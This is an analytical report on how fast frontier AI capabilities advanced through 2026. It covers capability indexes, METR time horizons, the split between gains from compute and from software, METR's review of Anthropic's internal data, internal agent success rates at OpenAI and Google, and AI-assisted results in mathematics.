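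The autumn rise looks steeper when measured only from the summer. The index rose at 27 points a year from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2. Over longer periods with the same endpoint, it rose at 21 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and at 17 from o1-mini in September 2024. All three rates are above 14 points a year, but only the rate over the shortest period suggests that the pace has doubled.

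About 1 in 20 scores should fall above a 90% forecast interval even if the trend hasn't changed. Over 13 record-setting models, the chance of at least one such score is about 49% if their scores are independent. GPT-6 Astra, with 169 points, was also above the trend, which had reached about 166 in September, so there are now two high scores in a row. But Epoch AI changes scores after release, and an earlier article by Lee gave GPT-6 Astra only 166 points. A new scoring method accounts for only about 1 point of change on average, and results from more benchmarks may explain the rest. A downward revision of 3 points would halve Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. Stewart calls Fable 5.2's result notable but just one data point.

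A change of leader can also bend the record line without any company speeding up. Suppose one company starts at 150 and gains 10 points a year, and another starts at 135 and gains 20. The second takes the lead after a year and a half, and the record then rises twice as fast. OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting models on Epoch AI's list, Google two and Anthropic one. If Anthropic keeps the lead, the record will rise at Anthropic's faster pace. But a change of leader can't fully explain the bend, because Anthropic's own pace has risen.

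Todd found the same effect in AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic came to make up a larger share of the revenue.

METR updated its time horizons on 20 November. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Greenblatt (2025) gives earlier doubling times in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

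| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's update, November 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The estimates come from different sets of tasks and models, so the table doesn't establish a smooth acceleration. METR's original chart already showed a doubling time of about four months for recent models, only 10% longer than the new figure. When ErnestScribbler varied the analysis of human task times, the doubling time changed by almost 10%. The update is good evidence that horizons have kept growing fast, but weak evidence of a recent speed-up.

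Counting people's failed attempts raised individual horizon estimates by 28–47%, but such a shift doesn't necessarily change the doubling time. If every horizon rises by 40%, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but its slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have used stronger people for harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more of METR's data. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the newest models' horizons are underestimated.

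Part of the earlier speed-up in horizons may have been an artefact. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so horizons could grow quickly while models were passing through that range. If this had caused the whole speed-up, growth should have slowed once models reached tasks of several hours, but it hasn't.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The pace of 2019 to 2025 would have given a little under 20. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached that mark before the year was over, with a horizon roughly double that expected from the old pace. The new tasks make the comparison inexact, but the measured horizon would have to be about twice the true one for the result to fit the old trend.

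METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, where progress may be slower. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap between people and current models, but not how fast it is closing. To measure that, METR would need to give the same tasks to older or future models.

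## How much of the recent gain comes from more computation

When a company releases a better model, it has usually both used more compute and improved its methods. A chart of scores over time can't separate the two causes, so researchers ask how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new score.

### How to split a gain

Suppose a company's new model scores 8 points higher than its last one and took 4 times as much training compute. Suppose also that, with unchanged methods, every tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase is about 0.6 of a tenfold one, so the extra compute accounts for 3 of the 8 points and software progress must account for the other 5. With the old methods, those 5 points would have taken another tenfold increase in compute, so the new methods are 10 times as efficient.

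Effective compute gives the same answer. At 5 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 8 points takes 10^(8/5), or about 40, times as much effective compute. The company used only 4 times as much real compute, so software supplied the remaining factor of 10. In general:

efficiency gain = 10^(points gained / points per tenfold increase) ÷ growth in training compute

The answer depends heavily on the slope of the line relating scores to compute, which is how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. The table splits the same 8-point gain using four different slopes.

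| Points per tenfold increase | Points from compute | Points from software | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 116 times |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 10 times |
| 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 times |
| 12 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 times |

Looking at the same two models, someone who believes the first row would conclude that the company had made a huge advance in its methods, while someone who believes the last row would conclude that it had mostly bought a bigger training run.

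Outsiders rarely know the slope, because measuring it requires training several models with the same methods and different amounts of compute, and the leading companies keep those results private. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind Epoch AI's index, based their main estimate on 12 of Meta's openly available Llama models. Much of the uncertainty in their results came from this slope.

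### Estimates of software progress

Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates in 2026. Its best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. It also estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year. We can use these two rates to estimate roughly how much of the growth in effective compute comes from compute itself.

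| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 41% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 29% |

The shares use a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain from software counts the same as a tenfold increase in compute. The best guess is that software contributes somewhat more than compute, but the range is too wide to rule out the opposite.

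The estimates behind this guess vary widely. A 2024 study by Ho and others found that software made initial training 3 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. In 2025, Aaron Scher guessed that training as a whole became 20 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got 3 times, with an interval from 2 to 40.

The simplest way to measure improvement in training methods is to pick a level of ability and see how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. This requires models with a known release date, a measure of ability and an estimate of training compute. There are few of these, partly because companies often don't publish their compute. With so few, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two companies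 probably had different methods all along, but treating the difference as one month's progress would imply an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

More elaborate statistical methods can lead to a similar mistake. The 2024 study assumed that every company's software was equally good at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

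Another problem is that later models can learn from earlier ones. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if researchers leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level that another model has already reached, but doesn't by itself take anyone past it. So a measure of how quickly others catch up can overstate how much the leading company gains from better software.

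Epoch AI still thinks software is probably becoming several times as efficient each year, because different methods and individual comparisons support this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Epoch AI calculates from this and similar models that software became 2 to 5 times as efficient each year. But MMLU is only one test, and a company can prepare a model for a well-known test without making it equally good at other things.

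### Innovations that pay off only at scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software became 10 times as efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They replaced a small modern transformer's improvements with older methods one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The researchers also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the kind of language model it replaced. Together, all the tested changes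 made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with other researchers' estimates for untested changes included, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

The missing gains appeared when they trained both designs at different sizes. For each design they fitted this formula:

prediction error − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. A is a constant, and α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the error. α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To halve the removable error, the transformer therefore needs about 1,700 times as much compute, and the LSTM about 31,000 times as much. This means the transformer's advantage keeps growing as companies train larger models.

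Epoch AI's figures of 6.3 and 26 times come from an earlier version of the paper and apply to 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 operations. The current version gives 7.9 and 29 times for two similar levels of error. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352 at about 10^22 operations, the scale of 2023's training runs.

They found one other innovation whose benefit grew with scale. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws had led companies to use most of their extra compute to make models larger. The 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. By 2023 this change gave a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they included gave a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, all the gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two innovations that depend on scale account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

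This makes software progress hard to measure even with perfect data. Suppose a company adopts a new design that is 10 times as efficient as the old one, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The company then trains one model with 10 times as much compute and another with 100 times as much. Compared with the old design, the new one is 20 times as efficient for the first model and 40 times for the second, so software seems to be improving fast even though the company hasn't changed the design.

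Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model to process each token. As compute grows at its historical rate, these models become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

So the compute share in the earlier table may understate how much progress depends on compute. In Epoch AI's best guess, compute directly supplies 41% of the growth. If half of the software gain also appears only because training runs keep getting larger, freezing their size would remove 71% of the growth. This is another reason to expect software progress to slow if compute growth does, besides the need for experiments in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Scale also affects which innovations people find, since a method that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small test.

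The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the results to runs roughly 100,000 times as large. If the difference between the two values of α is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860 times. The two innovations still account for most of the gain across this range, so the claim about scale is more certain than the total. But the study ends in 2023 and doesn't cover reinforcement learning (RL), so we can't use it to determine how much recent progress depends on scale.

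In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that innovations of this kind make a runaway loop less likely, but he thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. If a company compares its current methods with those from a few months earlier, both include the transformer, so the transformer's growing advantage cancels out and only recent inventions count. Estimates that use an older design as their baseline still include that advantage. Davidson's conclusion depends on his guess about how companies measure progress, so he asks them to publish the data that would settle the matter.

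### Better data instead of better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so they couldn't measure the effect of better data. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the measured software progress. Companies used to train on almost raw web text. They now filter it heavily, change the mix of subjects and add text written by other models for the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for RL. Epoch AI also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need larger runs.

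Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on their error in predicting text, because that error depends on the text a model was trained on.

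With a budget of 10^19 operations, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times, or a little under 2 times a year. That is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, although the experiment leaves out RL and anything the companies have kept secret. Recipes could also matter more with a larger budget, because the best ones may show their full advantage only at scale. People who filter web text may favour text that resembles benchmark questions, which would make data look more important than it is for other work.

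The earlier evidence on data is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues put its contribution at 3 times at most and call the figure highly uncertain. They cite one large comparison that found most older web collections within a factor of 3 of each other but claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection.

If data is the main source of progress, a company with a fixed number of chips has more room to improve. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems could start a runaway loop just by building better RL environments. But producing good data also takes computation. When a large model writes text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total usually leaves out the compute used to train and run the large model, so part of the efficiency gain comes from uncounted compute.

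### What pretraining leaves out

RL makes it even harder to tell how much of a gain comes from more computation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same error in predicting text, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of that gain came from RL. Looking only at pretraining would miss the gain, and counting all of it as software would ignore the compute that OpenAI used for RL and that o3 uses when it reasons at length. One study in Epoch AI's review estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from 10 times the training compute. These models also cost much more to run.

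Pretraining progress has also sped up. OpenAI measured the prediction error of 13 models on the same private sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that since February this error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025.

Their chart plots error against release dates, not compute, so the gain can't be split between compute and better methods as in the worked example. OpenAI may have found much better methods, trained much larger models, or both. gw favours a combination, in which OpenAI finally scaled up pretraining after two years of delay. The test text is code, so training on more or better code would also improve the results.

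### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has data that outsiders lack, and in 2026 it let METR look at much of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, the internal data covered pretraining, RL, the training compute used for each, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

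METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models affected this estimate, since an earlier one without the most recent of them was about 1.7. METR plotted each unreleased model at the date when most employees could use it.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The pace of progress may therefore have barely increased or nearly tripled, which is a practical example of Lewis's objection to the units of such indexes.

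When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The AECI used to rise by about 15.5 points a year and now rises by about 29. If the normal pace had been 20 points a year, the current pace would be only 1.45 times as fast.

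METR's overall judgement that progress is about twice as fast therefore rests on more than the AECI. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with this judgement. Anthropic's estimates had been rising too. According to Mowshowitz, the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published about six weeks earlier, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

### Ruling out faster growth in compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but compute could still supply a large part of the gain. Suppose growing compute supplied half of Anthropic's old progress, or 7.75 of the 15.5 points a year, and has kept growing at the same rate. It would still supply 7.75 points a year, which is now 27% of the total, but it wouldn't explain any of the increase. If compute had supplied two thirds of the old progress, its share would now be about 36%.

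This finding counts against the simplest version of the view that progress comes from more computation, but compute could still matter in other ways. dprkay points out that METR's sentence could mean only that training compute isn't doubling faster than before. In that case, a single unusually large run, such as the one that may have produced Claude Mythos Preview, could still account for part of the rise. A company can also get more from the same total by moving compute from pretraining to RL. dprkay suspects that RL's share may already be too high to double again, in which case these gains would soon run out. Compute for experiments is separate from training compute, and researchers with more of it would find better methods faster.

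METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the extra speed, not of all progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra is 0.9, of which AI supplies about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. If the true figure is 1.1, AI supplies only 0.08, which would be too small to notice. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026 and not to the whole year.

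The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more of them. However, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

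### What readers cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but couldn't publicly describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up are missing.

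An outsider would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to split Anthropic's gains between compute and software. Without them, readers can examine the rise in the AECI but have to trust METR's claim that training compute didn't speed it up. They also can't test the 80% figure or see whether the gains would continue if Anthropic's compute stopped growing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these limits.

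Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a method that doubles the pace of progress would be valuable to a competitor. But it also means that companies are least likely to publish the strongest evidence of acceleration.

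Readers have some reason to trust METR. It openly criticised the redactions, even though it noted that it could lose future access to companies by doing so. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's work. However, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

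Redactions can also hide how uncertain a company is. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below 2x. The company considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR read that version and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

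Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the argument. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain after seeing it.

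## Whether benchmark gains carry over to research and other work

METR's assessment of Anthropic relied heavily on benchmarks, whose tasks have clear instructions and an agreed scoring method. In research at an AI company, by contrast, a researcher may not know exactly what to ask for, the work depends on the company's own systems, and success can take weeks to judge. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how agents handle real tasks inside the companies, and agents do much worse on these tasks than one would expect from their benchmark results. Yet in the same months, AI helped solve mathematics problems that had gone unsolved for generations.

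### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company measures this. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. These times are estimates, whereas METR times real people. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate a lot. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have an uncertain outcome and agents succeed at 32 of the other 70, a rate of 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if agents failed at all the uncertain tasks, to 62%, if they succeeded at all of them.

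OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November, using an updated method. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

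Success rates also differ by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers criticised the agents' research judgment in interviews and complained about "AI slop". In the September data, a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI nevertheless considers that it has met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

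OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure capability alone. The success rates for two types of work show how large this effect could be. If every task delegated in March had been like writing serving code, agents would have succeeded at 25% of them. If 39% of October's tasks had been like watching training runs, the same agents would have succeeded at 46%. Almost the whole rise could therefore come from people learning what agents are good at. The September report found some evidence of such a shift in the notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement.

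The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes attributes part of the increase to a move to more expensive models. Such activity is a poor measure of how much research gets done. Researchers ran more experiments in August than in any earlier month on record, but OpenAI points out that its supply of compute had also grown.

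One survey question comes closer to measuring what the agents are worth. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier coding agents. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. Under Cotra's formula, which weights labour and compute equally, people would have to work 1.4 times as fast to offset the loss of 30% of compute. Both figures are far below the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff report. But the question was hypothetical, and the researchers may have imagined falling back on weaker agents rather than having no agents.

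### Benchmark horizons against internal ones

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate AI. Naam converted the ECI scores of the companies' models into METR time horizons and compared them with horizons based on work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Google's data come from the model card it published with Gemini 4 Argon.

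Naam's second comparison uses a horizon of 26.7 hours, which he infers for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on this, because two rates are just enough to determine the curve in METR's formula for time horizons. The last two rows of the table show the results of applying the formula to OpenAI's figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

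| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length with 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length with 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12, and it has hardly grown since March. But the 50% horizon has grown 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months. That is faster than METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months and a little slower than its recent trend. So the data support Naam's claim of slow growth at the 80% success rate but contradict it at 50%.

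The 50% figure is also more reliable than the 80% figure, because it lies inside the range of the data, while the 80% figure requires extending the curve down to tasks a tenth as long. If agents had succeeded at 33% or 37% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would still be between 2.1 and 2.3 hours, but the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 10 to 24 minutes.

### Objections to the comparison

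Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher can ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there, or to find a pattern the data don't contain, and no agent or person could succeed. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Leaving them in especially affects an 80% horizon, because if a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent only just reaches 80%. The table shows how the October estimate changes if we assume some share of the tasks is impossible and count only the rest.

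| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the others |
|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 1 hour 17 minutes |

There is a limit to how much of the gap impossible tasks can explain. If Naam is right that agents succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks, at most 20% of those tasks can be impossible. If 20% were impossible at every length, the horizon would rise about 2.7-fold and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to 12-fold. The gap would shrink further if longer tasks are impossible more often, which they may be because more can go wrong in them. OpenAI could settle how often tasks are impossible by having people attempt a sample of those that agents failed.

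Another objection is that the ECI may predict time horizons poorly. An error of 2 points in a score changes the horizon by a factor of only about 1.3, but the conversion from scores to horizons is less certain. METR's November update reportedly gives GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. If the same holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is about 3 hours, far less than 26.7 hours but still 14 times the 12 minutes inside OpenAI. At 50% success, its 40-hour horizon is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. So a large gap remains without the ECI, but it is smaller than any of Naam's ratios.

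METR's own figures can be unstable too. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon exceeded 270 hours under one way of scoring disputed runs, and that METR considered none of its three estimates of the horizon robust.

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google don't describe the best systems. Anthropic's public figures can't settle this because they measure how much of the company's own research and development Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so it could lead a quarter of the work and still often need help. The share also weights tasks by human working time, so one long task counts for as much as many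 short ones, and Claude itself supplies some of the ratings.

Anthropic was not far ahead on public tests in October. Stewart gives ECI scores of 169 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for both Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic and the other companies may have been using stronger unreleased models. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and wants it to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

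A difference in whose completion times are used could matter more than any of these three objections. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were ten times faster than the people METR hired. At that ratio, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes might take a skilled newcomer two hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the company's systems, while METR's times mostly come from newcomers, OpenAI's estimate for the same task would be much shorter. This could account for most of a 14-fold gap even if agents are no worse at real work than at benchmarks.

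Naam's ratios are therefore too uncertain to use as a correction factor, and his evidence that the gap is growing is weak. But his practical warning still holds. Employers mostly give work to people who know the job, so they should compare agents with those people. A forecaster who assumes that a one-week benchmark horizon means agents can take over a researcher's ordinary week will expect far too much, whether the gap comes from the agents' ability or from how the tasks were timed.

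### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by having its staff judge finished work. In October, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks in graphic design, research design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and was given about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

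Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for first place, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The leading models with private weights did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Stewart reports that models with public weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

With 11 tasks and one attempt each, the trial is too small to rank models of similar quality. A model that meets the standard half the time would pass five or six tasks on average, but could easily pass three or eight. Epoch AI also didn't count the time a draft might save an employee who corrects it. The pattern across types of work is more informative because other studies found it too. It is consistent with the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment and with Kinniment and colleagues'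 tests, where METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a likely explanation, because it depends on checking whether an attempt succeeded. A company can check a million programs overnight, but some choices, such as Newsroom America's example of a new research direction, may take months to evaluate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that researchers have to backtrack and try unconventional approaches, which tests with quick, clear answers don't measure.

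Gains can still carry over to tasks that a model hasn't practised. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards over many fights. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Models were trained on a lot of text about the game, which is nearly ten years old, so Epoch AI also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its runs in the sequel, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel is easier at that setting, and top human players win an estimated 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. But if GPT-6 Astra had relied mainly on text about the original, it should have done much worse in the sequel. Because each run ends in a clear win or loss, this is evidence that gains transfer to new tasks with a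 clear result, not to tasks that depend on judgment.

### Open problems in mathematics

The best evidence that AI can now do a different kind of work comes from mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. These were roughly 9% of a list of about 4,000 problems that the model had worked from, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The conjecture dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

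Unlike a benchmark question, an open problem has no existing answer that could have leaked into the training data. Its difficulty also doesn't depend on a fitted curve, because experts have already tried and failed to solve it. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has resisted proof for more than 150 years. A count of 372 is harder to interpret, because some open problems are hard while others have attracted little attention, and "progress" can mean a small step.

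The results also needed checking. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI expects AI research to face a similar burden as agents produce more candidate improvements than people can review. Mathematicians can leave much of the checking to a proof checker. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code for a proof checker. A person still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem. AI companies have no equivalent tool for checking ideas about how to train a model.

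A correct proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. *anaguma's Shortform*, a page of forum posts begun in 2024, relays a dispute about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI researchers told him that an internal model had proved that solutions can become infinite in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. That would settle another of the Millennium Prize problems. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the problem with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had published computer-checked proofs of related results. They had been putting their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster worried that OpenAI had trained on those drafts. If it had, the proof would still be correct, but the two mathematicians would deserve part of the credit for its ideas.

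### What a proof shows whatever it cost

Outsiders know very little about how much compute these results took. A single prompt limits the human help a model receives but not the computation, because the model can reason for days or make thousands of attempts before it answers. The best clue is about training compute, and it doesn't show how much inference compute the proof needed. gw guesses that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same initial training. By gw's account, that model came five or six months after the one OpenAI called Spud, and outsiders estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. That leaves time for a much larger run, so extra training compute may well have contributed.

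But the ability would still be real even if the bill were large. Anyone with enough time can open Ord's combination lock, because it has only about a thousand settings. But if a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^100 possible proofs. The largest training runs use around 10^27 operations, so no company could find the right proof by trying them all. Now suppose a model picks the right step with a fixed probability each time, and a checker examines every finished attempt.

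| Chance of the right step | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10^100 |
| 50% | about 10^30 |
| 90% | about 38,000 |
| 95% | about 170 |

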